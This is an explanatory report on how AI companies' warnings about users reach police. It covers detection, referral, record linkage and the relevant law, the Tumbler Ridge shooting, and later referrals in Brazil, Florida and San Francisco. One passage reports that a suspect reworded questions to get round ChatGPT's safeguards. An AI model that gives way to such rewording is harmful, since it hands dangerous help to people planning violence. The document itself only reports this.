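# Combining AI companies' warnings about users with police and public-safety records

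## How a warning from an AI company reaches police records

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what their users type for signs of planned violence and child abuse, and pass some of what they find to the authorities. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent police more than 200 cases in that quarter but gave no baseline for judging the number. Police and other public bodies keep records of emergency calls to an address, earlier tips, arrests and reports from banks. An officer who receives a company's warning can check it against those records.

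The argument for combining a company's warning with police records is that each side lacks information the other may have. A reviewer at the company can read the conversation but cannot tell whether the user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate before, or writes crime novels. A police officer may have that history in a case file (the records an agency already holds on a person, address or incident) but has not seen the conversation. Either the conversation or the file can look harmless alone. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* recounts that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence and did not tell police, and that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Combining the two sources offers corroboration, meaning that confidence in the warning rises or falls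 because a separate source supports or contradicts it.

### Six stages

The route has six stages: automated detection, human review, referral, identification of the person, a search of existing records, and action or closure. This section uses OpenAI as the example because it has published a fairly full account of its own part. Other companies may work differently.

Software detects signs of possible harm in users' activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching can find copies of known abuse images but not newly typed threats, so detecting threats of violence depends mostly on software that estimates what a person means. This detection produces a provider flag, an internal mark that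 a user's activity may signal serious harm. At this point, only the company's own reviewers receive the flag and the conversation.

Those reviewers read the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a smaller group who assess the risk against structured criteria. Most bans for violence stay between the company and the user. The reviewers use only information from the company's own systems.

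A referral is the company's decision to send a flagged case to police or another public body, and it is the first time information leaves the company. OpenAI makes a referral when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It calls its criteria flexible, because a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, the means and the timing. The company does not list what it includes in a referral. An officer who receives a summary and an email address has much less to work with than one who receives a full transcript and a billing name.

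Police then have to identify the person behind the account. OpenAI's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists names, email addresses, payment information and transaction histories as examples of account data it can disclose. A payment card is a good lead, but a free account may be under an invented name, and relatives may share a login. Deciding whether two records, such as an account and a police file, concern the same person is called record linkage, and every later stage depends on it. If the referral doesn't identify anyone, police must go back to the company with a legal demand.

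Once an officer or analyst has a name, they search the case files for it. This is part of triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency and credibility before anyone investigates. The search may find a record that supports the warning, one that weakens it, or nothing. Finding nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because the person may never have come to police attention, or the relevant file may be held by another agency or filed under a different spelling.

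Finally, police act on the warning or close the case. They may visit the user, conduct interviews, bring in a mental-health team or apply for a warrant. They also have limited time to secure the user's data. In its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) commits to preserving a user's data for 90 days when US authorities make a valid request, and for another 90 if they ask again. It warns that without such a request it may not keep the records. If an agency closes a case and reopens it a year later, it may still have its own note of the referral after the conversation has been deleted.

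### Three degrees of joining

How much harm a referral can do depends on what police do with it. It can do the least if they search their records for the person once, to decide how to handle the referral, and add nothing to the person's file. It can do more if they store the referral in that file, where anyone who looks the person up later will find it. It can do the most if they feed it into a score or a watchlist, where it counts against the person without anyone reading it again.

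Even a single search opens a person's past to an officer who may have had no other reason to look, and a wrong result can send police to the door of somebody who has done nothing. Van Dort reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI itself has raised that worry, and adds that startled people and police can escalate an encounter into serious harm. Still, the search informs one decision, and the officer who makes it knows what prompted the search.

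A mistaken referral can mislead police long after it is filed. Suppose police look into a referral, find that the user was writing a novel, and file it anyway. Two years later, an officer answering a noise complaint reads that an AI company once reported this resident for threatening violence, and by then the conversation may no longer exist to check. If the company refers the same user again, the old entry can look like independent corroboration, even though both referrals may come from the same software reacting to the same way of writing. There is still good reason to keep referrals, because some warnings are meaningful only as part of a series, and nobody can see the series if every agency discards its referrals.

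When a warning is included in a score or watchlist, police no longer read the original entry, so they miss the chance to notice that it is old or has little detail. A scoring program adds the entry to a total, which may change how police treat the person even though nothing new has happened. If other agencies receive the list, anyone who wants to correct a mistake has to find every copy.

In its policy on government requests, OpenAI promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government that has demanded it, unless the law forbids notice or circumstances are exceptional, as in some emergencies. The promise does not cover referrals that the company makes on its own initiative, so someone who ends up in a police file this way may never learn of it and therefore could not contest it.

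### Volunteered and demanded information

The same conversation can reach a police file through a referral or a demand, but the safeguards differ. A company can make a referral without a judge reviewing the decision, while police need legal authority to make a demand. For users served by its US company, OpenAI asks American police for at least a subpoena before disclosing account details and a warrant before disclosing what a user wrote. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland are served by its Irish company, which asks Irish police for an order authorised by a judge and generally sends other countries' police through diplomatic channels.

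Emergency requests fall between legal demands and voluntary referrals. Police ask for data without a warrant and explain why there is no time to get one, and the company decides whether to disclose it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, compared with 62 of 75 demands for content. Ten is a small number, and the report does not explain the refusals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, compared with more than 200 referrals in the next quarter alone. This suggests that police now get urgent information mostly because the company volunteers it.

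Police can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, discusses a federal warrant that led OpenAI to identify one user from a particular prompt. She argues that a company that can do this could presumably also list every account that entered a given prompt. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which on its face rules out such lists. Pfefferkorn considers it an open question whether the company would keep to that policy under pressure.

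### What the law permits and what it requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs these disclosures and generally bars communications providers from giving the contents of customers' messages to the government. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), covers emergencies. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may disclose messages if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so it does not extend to a user's whole history. The good-faith test protects a company that turns out to be wrong, but it offers less protection to one acting on a vague worry about what a user might do next year, because that is hard to describe as an emergency.

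Congress wrote the Act in 1986, and whether it covers chatbots is debatable. Pfefferkorn thinks it fits them well. Courts have long treated what people type into search engines and web forms as the contents of electronic communications, even though only a machine receives it, and she sees no reason to treat prompts and replies differently. She also notes that the federal agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, but concedes that he may have copied the wording from a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots. The question matters less for referrals than it might seem, because if the Act did not apply, neither would its ban on disclosure or the exception to that ban, and companies would probably have more freedom to report.

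The exception only permits disclosure. Van Dort finds that neither the Act nor any other US law requires a provider to tell police about a credible and serious threat. Providers that learn of child exploitation, however, must report it to the CyberTipline, the national reporting system. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, several hundred times its recent rate of referrals to police. This is partly because of the legal duty and partly because software can recognise known images far more easily than intentions. Some states have begun to regulate chatbots directly, but the duties they impose may not involve police. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York's law on AI companions requires operators to refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services.

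Canadian law is similar. The federal privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets an organisation disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but, on Van Dort's reading, does not require it to. Giansante also finds no clear framework that requires AI companies to alert the authorities, and contrasts them with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering.

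European Union law does require providers to report some threats. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main statute on online services, a hosting provider that "becomes aware" of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify that state, it must inform the police where it is based, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. The threshold is lower than the American one, since a suspicion is enough and the crime may already have happened. The article is in the part of the Act that covers hosting services in general, as the chapter headings in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* show, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large platforms. The article does not require providers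 to scan conversations, but those that do will become aware of more, and it leaves unclear whether a flag that no human has read counts as awareness.

Scholars disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which the Act defines as a service that stores information provided by users at their request. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative models fall outside this definition because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that this argument overlooks the prompts, which users write, and that users show they want the company to keep their chats by returning to old ones. This is a good answer for Article 18, since the sign of danger will usually be in what the user typed. It is weaker on whether users request storage, because someone who asks a chatbot a question wants a reply, and Lorente and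 Gardhouse have to infer the wish for storage. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, also thinks that chatbots fit the hosting definition, but says that current rules leave them in a "grey zone".

The European Commission's decision of 31 August 2026 to designate ChatGPT a very large online search engine did not settle whether Article 18 applies to stored prompts. The designation brings risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read it as applying to the search function and leaving the status of ordinary chat open. Article 18 applies to hosting services of any size, and lawyers disagree about whether even search engines are hosts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services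 covered and reports on user notices under Article 16, another hosting duty. This is only weak evidence that the company accepts the hosting label for ChatGPT, because the same report also covers a developer forum and a video generator. Article 18 probably does apply to stored prompts, but there is enough doubt for a company to contest it. It is also unsettled which crimes trigger the article. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) follows a consultation that asked, among other things, which offences fall within Article 18 under national law.

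### Where the route can fail

One of the four failures built into this route is over-reporting, which means sending reports so weak or so numerous that they make the true cases harder to find. A company faces public anger if it stays silent before an attack, but usually faces no consequences for sending police a worthless report. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, would give companies even more reason to over-report.

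Wrong matches arise when police try to identify the person using an account. After a wrong match, officers go to a stranger's home and do not read the actual user's history.

Most people who write alarming things to a chatbot will never hurt anyone, so a system that stores every referral will mostly hold lasting records of innocent people.

The effects can also be unequal, even when the company makes no mistake. Police files record where officers have gone and whom they have stopped, as well as who has done harm. If two users type the same sentence and receive the same flag, a search of police records is more likely to return something for the one who lives on a heavily patrolled street, and an officer may take that record as corroboration of the flag.

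## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account and a police history that were never joined

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence and banned her account. Officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had visited her family's home repeatedly and had once taken guns from it. Neither organisation knew about the warning signs the other had seen until after the attack. Much of the evidence is still sealed or disputed, but enough is public to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had told the police.

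Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. In *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (BC Coroners Service, 2026), Jatinder Baidwan lists the victims as two adults and six children, killed at a private home and the local secondary school. Police also counted eight victims, and about 25 people injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Some reports, including Hitchins's *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (2026), put the toll at nine because they count the shooter.

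### Two timelines

OpenAI's side of the chronology comes mainly from O'Leary (2026), a letter the company's vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The police side comes from warrant applications and from CTV News's report of a press conference that RCMP deputy commissioner Dwayne McDonald gave the day after the attack. News organisations went to court to obtain the warrant applications and received heavily redacted copies, which CFJC Today covered in *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

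| Date | OpenAI | RCMP |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the attack | No known involvement | Officers visit the home repeatedly over Van Rootselaar's mental health and apprehend her for assessment. They seize guns there and later return them to the lawful owner. |
| June 2025 | Software detects her account, staff review it, and the company bans it without a referral. | Receives no warning |
| Some time in 2025 | No known involvement | Has its last contact with her before the attack |
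| After the ban | Does not notice that she is using a second account | Receives no warning |
| 15 February 2026 | Has by now found both accounts | Learns of both accounts from the FBI |
| 26 February 2026 | Tells Canadian ministers that it would now refer the account it banned in June | Investigation continues |
| 6 March 2026 | Has 14 days to hand over the records of both accounts | Obtains a judge's order for those records |

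### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's reviewers found that the user had broken the company's rules, and the company closed the account. It decided not to tell the police because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

Mother Jones (2026) reported that OpenAI's software had flagged extensive activity by a user who described scenarios involving gun violence, and that a group of employees discussed whether to notify the police before the company's leaders decided against it. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them. In litigation over the shooting, lawyers for a 12-year-old survivor allege that the safety team urged management to call the authorities, and that the software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

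No court has ruled on those allegations. If they are true, leaders overruled their own specialists, which is more serious than deciding a question that divided staff. The word "planning" is also in dispute, since O'Leary says the company saw no planning that was credible and imminent. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can plan an attack that is still months away, and a software label covers a whole category of text, which may include fiction.

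Much of the information that would have made the danger credible was in police files. OpenAI could have connected the conversations to those files only by referring the account to police, which its threshold ruled out. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's account, but also many others belonging to people about whom police had no information.

The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who come back, but O'Leary concedes that the company discovered the second account only after police had released Van Rootselaar's name. Neither O'Leary nor the police have said publicly when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she typed there. The survivor's lawyers allege that she used it to continue the earlier conversations. OpenAI failed to link its own records of the two accounts, although it presumably had technical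 data on both that a police force would not have had.

### The letter of 26 February

Writing two days after a meeting with four Canadian ministers, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. She also promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to local support.

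Most importantly, she wrote that under its revised criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today. This amounts to admitting that the old criteria were too narrow. It is weak evidence that the new ones work, because everyone who applied them to this account already knew what the user had gone on to do.

O'Leary also does not mention in the letter anyone reviewing the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. She says that outside experts began helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the company may have loosened them before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use by the end of 2025, a review of the earlier bans could have produced a late referral.

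### What the police had on file

McDonald said officers had visited the home multiple times over several years because of the suspect's mental health. They had also apprehended her under the Mental Health Act, the provincial law on compulsory assessment and treatment. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) reports that police took her into custody "at times", which suggests they did so more than once.

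He said only that the last contact was "sometime last year", meaning 2025. If it was before June, the police had dealt with her recently when OpenAI banned her. If it was later, officers met her without knowing about the ban, and a referral in their files could have changed how they handled it.

The guns are the most important part of the file. Some years before the attack, officers seized firearms from the home under the Criminal Code. The lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return, and nobody faced charges over them. Van Rootselaar's firearms licence had expired, and she had no guns registered in her name. Global News learned of sealed court documents that could explain why police took the guns and why the owner got them back. Without those documents, outsiders cannot tell whether returning them was a mistake.

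Van Rootselaar may have had at least one of those guns back by the time of the attack. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged James Bryant of Washington state with conspiring with her online. Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and the accusations are unproven (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*). The weapons in the FBI's complaint include an SKS rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated (The Canadian Press, 2026, *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP*).

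In its complaint, the FBI alleges that about six months before the attack, Van Rootselaar told Bryant she had stolen guns and ammunition from her family's safe and was hiding them in her room. *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports this claim and another, that she had earlier spent time in an institution after setting fire to her room. The FBI got the story of the safe from Bryant, who is now a defendant, so it needs support from other evidence. If it is true, Van Rootselaar took the guns around August 2025, roughly two months after OpenAI banned her.

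### Would a referral have reached the right person?

A referral in June 2025 would first have had to get from OpenAI in San Francisco to a police detachment in northern British Columbia. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact only after the attack. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that an RCMP spokesman confirmed the company had approached the force after the shooting. However, investigators wrote in a warrant application that they heard about the two accounts from the FBI. An earlier referral might also have gone through the FBI. Even a delay of weeks would have mattered little, since the attack was almost eight months away.

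Matching the account to a person would have been harder. On the day of the shooting, the incident commander identified the suspect as Jesse Jacobs and listed "Jesse Vanrootselaar" as a possible second attacker. Police also had the name Jesse Strang, and a caller had given them a nickname. They watched the school's video footage and confirmed there was only one shooter. MacMahon and Holliday (2026), in *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*, link the confusion to the names the suspect had used before and after her gender transition.

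An officer who searched for only one of those surnames in June could have missed entries under another. But with no attack under way, the officer would have had more time to look. Police had been to the home so often that the address would probably have linked the entries, and in a small town a colleague might have recognised her.

The match would also have depended on what she told OpenAI when she opened the account, which is not public. The company found the second account after hearing her name, so at least one account probably contained the name or some detail that led to it. This makes a correct match more plausible, although finding a known person's account is easier than working out who is behind an account. On the public evidence, a correct match was likely but not certain.

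### What the file and the referral would have added to each other

Officers would have learned from the police file that the user had been in crisis before and that there had been guns in the home. OpenAI's reviewers did not know either fact. A user who describes gun violence is more worrying if she may be able to get a gun.

Just as important, police would have learned from the referral that Van Rootselaar was thinking about killing other people. Nothing they have released suggests they already knew this. From what police have said in public, officers knew her as someone with mental-health problems, in a home that had once contained seized guns. The conversations would have given them a reason to look at those old entries differently. The corroboration would have been independent, because neither the officers who wrote the entries nor OpenAI's reviewers had seen the other's records.

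Still, the file might have reassured an officer. Police had seized the guns and then returned them to their lawful owner without charging anyone, so it could look as if the authorities had already examined the problem and settled it. Mental-health calls indicate illness and distress, and most people with such a history never attack anyone.

An interest in guns was not unusual in this family either. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, Van Rootselaar's mother used Facebook in 2021 to promote her child's YouTube channel about hunting and firearms. Van Rootselaar also posted a photograph of herself on Reddit, carrying a gun on the way to a hunt. An officer who knew all this might have taken the ChatGPT conversations more seriously, or might have dismissed them as a teenage hunter writing about guns.

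Some of the most explicit evidence was on other companies' systems. Van Rootselaar's account on the game platform Roblox had been used to build a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. Roblox removed the simulation the day after the attack and told CTV News that it had received only seven visits. According to the FBI complaint, as described in *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026), she discussed possible targets with Bryant on the chat service Discord in August 2025 and said she wanted to carry out the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. American authorities say Discord reported those chats shortly after the attack. OpenAI and the RCMP would not have seen these messages even if they had shared all their information in June, because she had not yet written them.

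### What police could lawfully have done

Police would most likely have responded to a referral with a visit. Officers do not need a warrant to knock on a door and ask to talk, and they had been to this home many times. If they had found Van Rootselaar in a dangerous state, they could have considered apprehending her again under the Mental Health Act. An apprehension leads to an assessment, but it may not keep a person in hospital for long. After her earlier apprehensions, and whatever care followed them, she was living at home again.

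An arrest was much less likely. Nothing public shows that the conversations OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 amounted to a crime. Police could have applied for a court order for the full record of her chats. In March 2026 a judge signed one on the same day the officer dated his application, but by then the officer was investigating eight killings. In June 2025 he would have had only a company's warning about violent scenarios, and a judge might not have considered that enough.

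The best chance of preventing the attack was to control access to the guns. Officers could have asked who had access to them and how the family stored them, and could have seized them again if they had legal grounds. Police had already removed guns from this home once, but the removal was not permanent.

If the FBI's account is right, any guns in the home in June were still in the family safe. Officers who visited that month might have found nothing illegal, but they could have told the parents what their daughter had been writing, and the parents might have changed the lock or moved the guns before August. This is the most plausible way a referral could have saved lives, but the family would have had to take the warning seriously and keep the guns out of her reach until February. Van Rootselaar could also have looked for weapons elsewhere. The FBI alleges that she persuaded another person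 to buy ammunition for her.

A second referral in the autumn would have had a better chance of success. According to the FBI, there were stolen guns in her bedroom by then, and a search could have found them. The June referral would already have been on file, so officers would have seen a pattern of behaviour, whereas a single warning might have looked like a passing fantasy. They would still have needed grounds for a search, which the conversations on the second account might have supplied. But a second referral would have required OpenAI to notice that account, which it failed to do.

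A referral in June would therefore probably have brought police to the right home. It is much less certain that the referral would have prevented the shooting, because the guns would have had to stay out of her reach for almost eight months.

### What is still secret, and the inquest

The largest gap in the public evidence is the content of the conversations. In September 2026 Mother Jones published what it says are exchanges between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) points out that it does not disclose its sources. Journalists received copies of the warrant applications with the descriptions of the two accounts and seven pages about her social media activity blacked out. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if the June conversations read like a story than if they contained a plan, and a police visit might also have ended more quickly.

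In a letter of 23 September, RCMP commissioner Mike Duheme refused to release details of the firearms while the investigation was active and said he could not predict when it would finish (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it’s still too soon to release details*). British Columbia's public safety minister had said in May that the investigation was in its final stages (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*). It is therefore still unconfirmed whether Van Rootselaar used any of the guns that police had seized and later returned. This matters a great deal for the argument about prevention, because officers might have been able to seize those guns again.

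A coroner's inquest may fill some of these gaps. Baidwan ordered it on 3 March 2026, and a jury of five to seven people will hear evidence in public and make recommendations. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will consider AI's role in the events, how the shooter acquired her weapons and what mental-health services exist in remote areas. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* quotes Baidwan as stressing that "we are not a fault-finding process", so the jury will not rule on whether OpenAI or the RCMP is legally to blame. But it could publicly compare what each of them knew in June 2025.

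Duheme has promised that the RCMP will participate fully if the coroner calls its officers. Baidwan said he would announce the timing once his service finished its investigation, and no hearing date appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Some evidence about the guns may come out sooner in Seattle, where Bryant's trial is due to begin on 21 December.

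## What referrals by AI companies have led to since

OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, and two months later it published its criteria for such referrals. Details of four referrals have since become public, two by OpenAI and two by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. One user pleaded guilty, one faces a felony charge, one spent 54 days in custody without being charged, and one said he had been joking.

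### OpenAI's test for a referral

The test OpenAI published on 28 April 2026 is whether there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This is broader than the "credible and imminent planning" the company had looked for in the Tumbler Ridge account, because someone can pose a risk without having typed out a plan. The user also does not need to have stated a target, means and timing.

A rule that required all three would miss a user who writes every night about hating his classmates and mentions a rifle, but never gives a date. Under the April criteria, reviewers can refer him because of the pattern. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

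The flexibility does not fit well with the policy's older requirement that a threat be imminent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier statement that reviewers could report users who posed an imminent threat to others. If a user gives no date, reviewers have to infer urgency from other signs, such as his tone or how quickly his messages are getting worse. Police also have less to check. They have nobody to warn if they don't know the target, and they cannot easily decide which referral to handle first when there is no date.

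Patricia Peck, a professor who specialises in digital law, told the BBC that a company may have a legal duty to act when there is a specific victim, available means and an immediate risk. OpenAI does not require three similar elements before it reports a user, so by her standard some of its reports are voluntary.

Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI does not say whether it tells the police when a user it referred to them wins an appeal, so a referral could stay in a police file after the company has decided that the conversation behind it did not justify a ban.

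### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or slightly more than two a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the number. Rijo points out that OpenAI also did not say which agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. The company did not say how many referrals turned out to be wrong.

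Without an earlier total, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the April criteria increased referrals. The 200 could be mostly serious plots or mostly people venting, and there are no outcomes to show which. A list of countries, also missing, would help show how quickly referrals reach police, because one sent to a force with a direct contact at OpenAI may arrive within hours, while one that crosses a border may pass through several offices first.

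OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a farmer in Brazil and one about a man in Florida. Police arrested the farmer on 19 June, before the third quarter began, so at most one of the two examples belongs to the total OpenAI was announcing. It is odd that OpenAI, with more than 200 recent cases, relied on press coverage to show that the referrals worked. It may be protecting investigations, or it may seldom learn what police found.

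OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with an update every six months. The report is to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to possible violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, outcomes or error rates.

The October post also announced steps short of a referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In some homes this alert is a useful alternative to the police, because a parent can lock up a gun the same evening, but it doesn't help with adults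 or with teenagers whose parents never linked the accounts.

### Brazil: from OpenAI to an arrest

For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo sent ChatGPT messages that police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) says that OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which notified the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case to the state police, who arrested the man three days later.

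Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said his officers gave the case priority because the father was allegedly planning to kill the boy before 20 June. If so, they arrived about a day before that deadline. The date OpenAI contacted the FBI does not appear to be public, so it is unclear how long the earlier transfers took.

The transfers also made the source of the warning less clear. A week after the arrest, Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026) credited the FBI in its headline with identifying the plan. A police file could easily contain the same mistake. An officer will probably trust an entry that reads "FBI alert" more than a note that an AI company's software flagged a chat. An officer who finds both may take them for two separate warnings.

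Andrade said that what police found at the scene confirmed everything OpenAI had given them. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which officers thought might mean he intended to kill himself. The rope fits what the man had written about wanting to die. The bottles could support the police claim that he had researched poisons, including ricin, but only if laboratory tests find poison in them. Neither the rope nor the bottles show that he meant to kill his son. Police had certainly found the right man, but that doesn't prove he meant what he wrote.

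He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody because the investigation had been delayed. He must accept electronic monitoring and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. By mid-September he still faced no charges. Police were examining his phone, partly to find out whether he had approached a hired killer, as he allegedly told ChatGPT he had. This could decide the case, because Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no step towards violence.

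The monitoring and the ban on contact may have protected the child even if no prosecution follows. They would also be a heavy burden on the man if he never intended harm, and the public evidence does not settle whether he did.

### Prompts without replies

The defence also objects that investigators received the farmer's prompts without ChatGPT's replies. Andrade confirms that his police team never got the replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian republication of the BBC's report. OpenAI did not tell the BBC why they were missing. The FBI or the ministry might have removed them, since the material passed through both, but investigators attribute the omission to OpenAI.

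Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer the BBC consulted, said the messages could not be assessed without the whole exchange, which would show whether ChatGPT was reacting to the man or steering him. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, also reports that specialists doubt how far such messages can serve as evidence without the full context.

If a user opens a conversation by typing that he would do it on Friday, with the rifle, the message is alarming. It is much less so if the chatbot had just asked what the villain of his story would do next. The chatbot's replies can also count against the user. Brazilian investigators say that the farmer reworded questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. The best evidence for that would be a series of refusals, each followed by a new version of the question, but the police did not receive ChatGPT's half of the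 conversation.

The omission becomes more harmful once a referral enters a file. Detectives on the original case know that the replies are missing and can ask for them. Someone who opens the file later may see only a page of first-person statements that reads like a confession. Other police records can't replace the missing replies. A record of an earlier domestic dispute might show that a man has been violent, but not what question he was answering when he typed a sentence. An officer might mistake the dispute for corroboration and stop asking what the sentence meant.

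Andrade said this was the first case in his state to begin with a warning from an AI company, and the third in Brazil. Fernandes thinks the referral was understandable because the alleged victim was an identifiable child. She warned against making such investigations routine, since police could then investigate anyone whose words an AI system had classified as a threat.

### Florida: evidence outside the chat

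OpenAI's other example is a stalking case from South Palm Beach. Berrien writes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that a 25-year-old former bank analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he described waiting for her with flowers outside her gym and shooting her if she rejected him. He also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

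OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He was also repeatedly calling and texting the woman, and had sent her photographs of the guns. Under a plea deal, he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, and avoided prison.

This is the clearest public example of a referral that other evidence supported. The woman had received the calls and photographs herself, so they did not depend on OpenAI's software or on anyone's reading of a chat. They also made the case much easier to prosecute than the Brazilian one, because harassment is a crime whether or not the harasser uses a chatbot. But the corroboration came from the victim, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the police already had a file on the man. If she had complained to the police earlier, a search of their records might have turned up the same evidence within minutes of the referral.

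It is harder to judge how much harm the referral prevented. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes the referral as having plausibly prevented harm. An AI system wrote that summary. The man had guns and a deadline, but nobody can know whether he would have acted, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "plausibly".

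### Anthropic's two referrals

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a police report that The San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned the account and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The user told the newspaper that he had been joking, and as of 4 September police had not arrested or charged him.

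A gap of more than three days is long for a threat involving a rifle, but a spokesperson said the company's safeguards process had worked as intended. According to the police report, Anthropic said the man intended to kill its employees, which is broader than a threat against Amodei. He may have written more than the newspaper quoted, or people may have broadened the threat when summarising it. Officers who had the conversation itself could tell which happened. Anthropic was reporting a threat against its own staff, as any employer might, so the case is weak evidence of how it handles threats against strangers.

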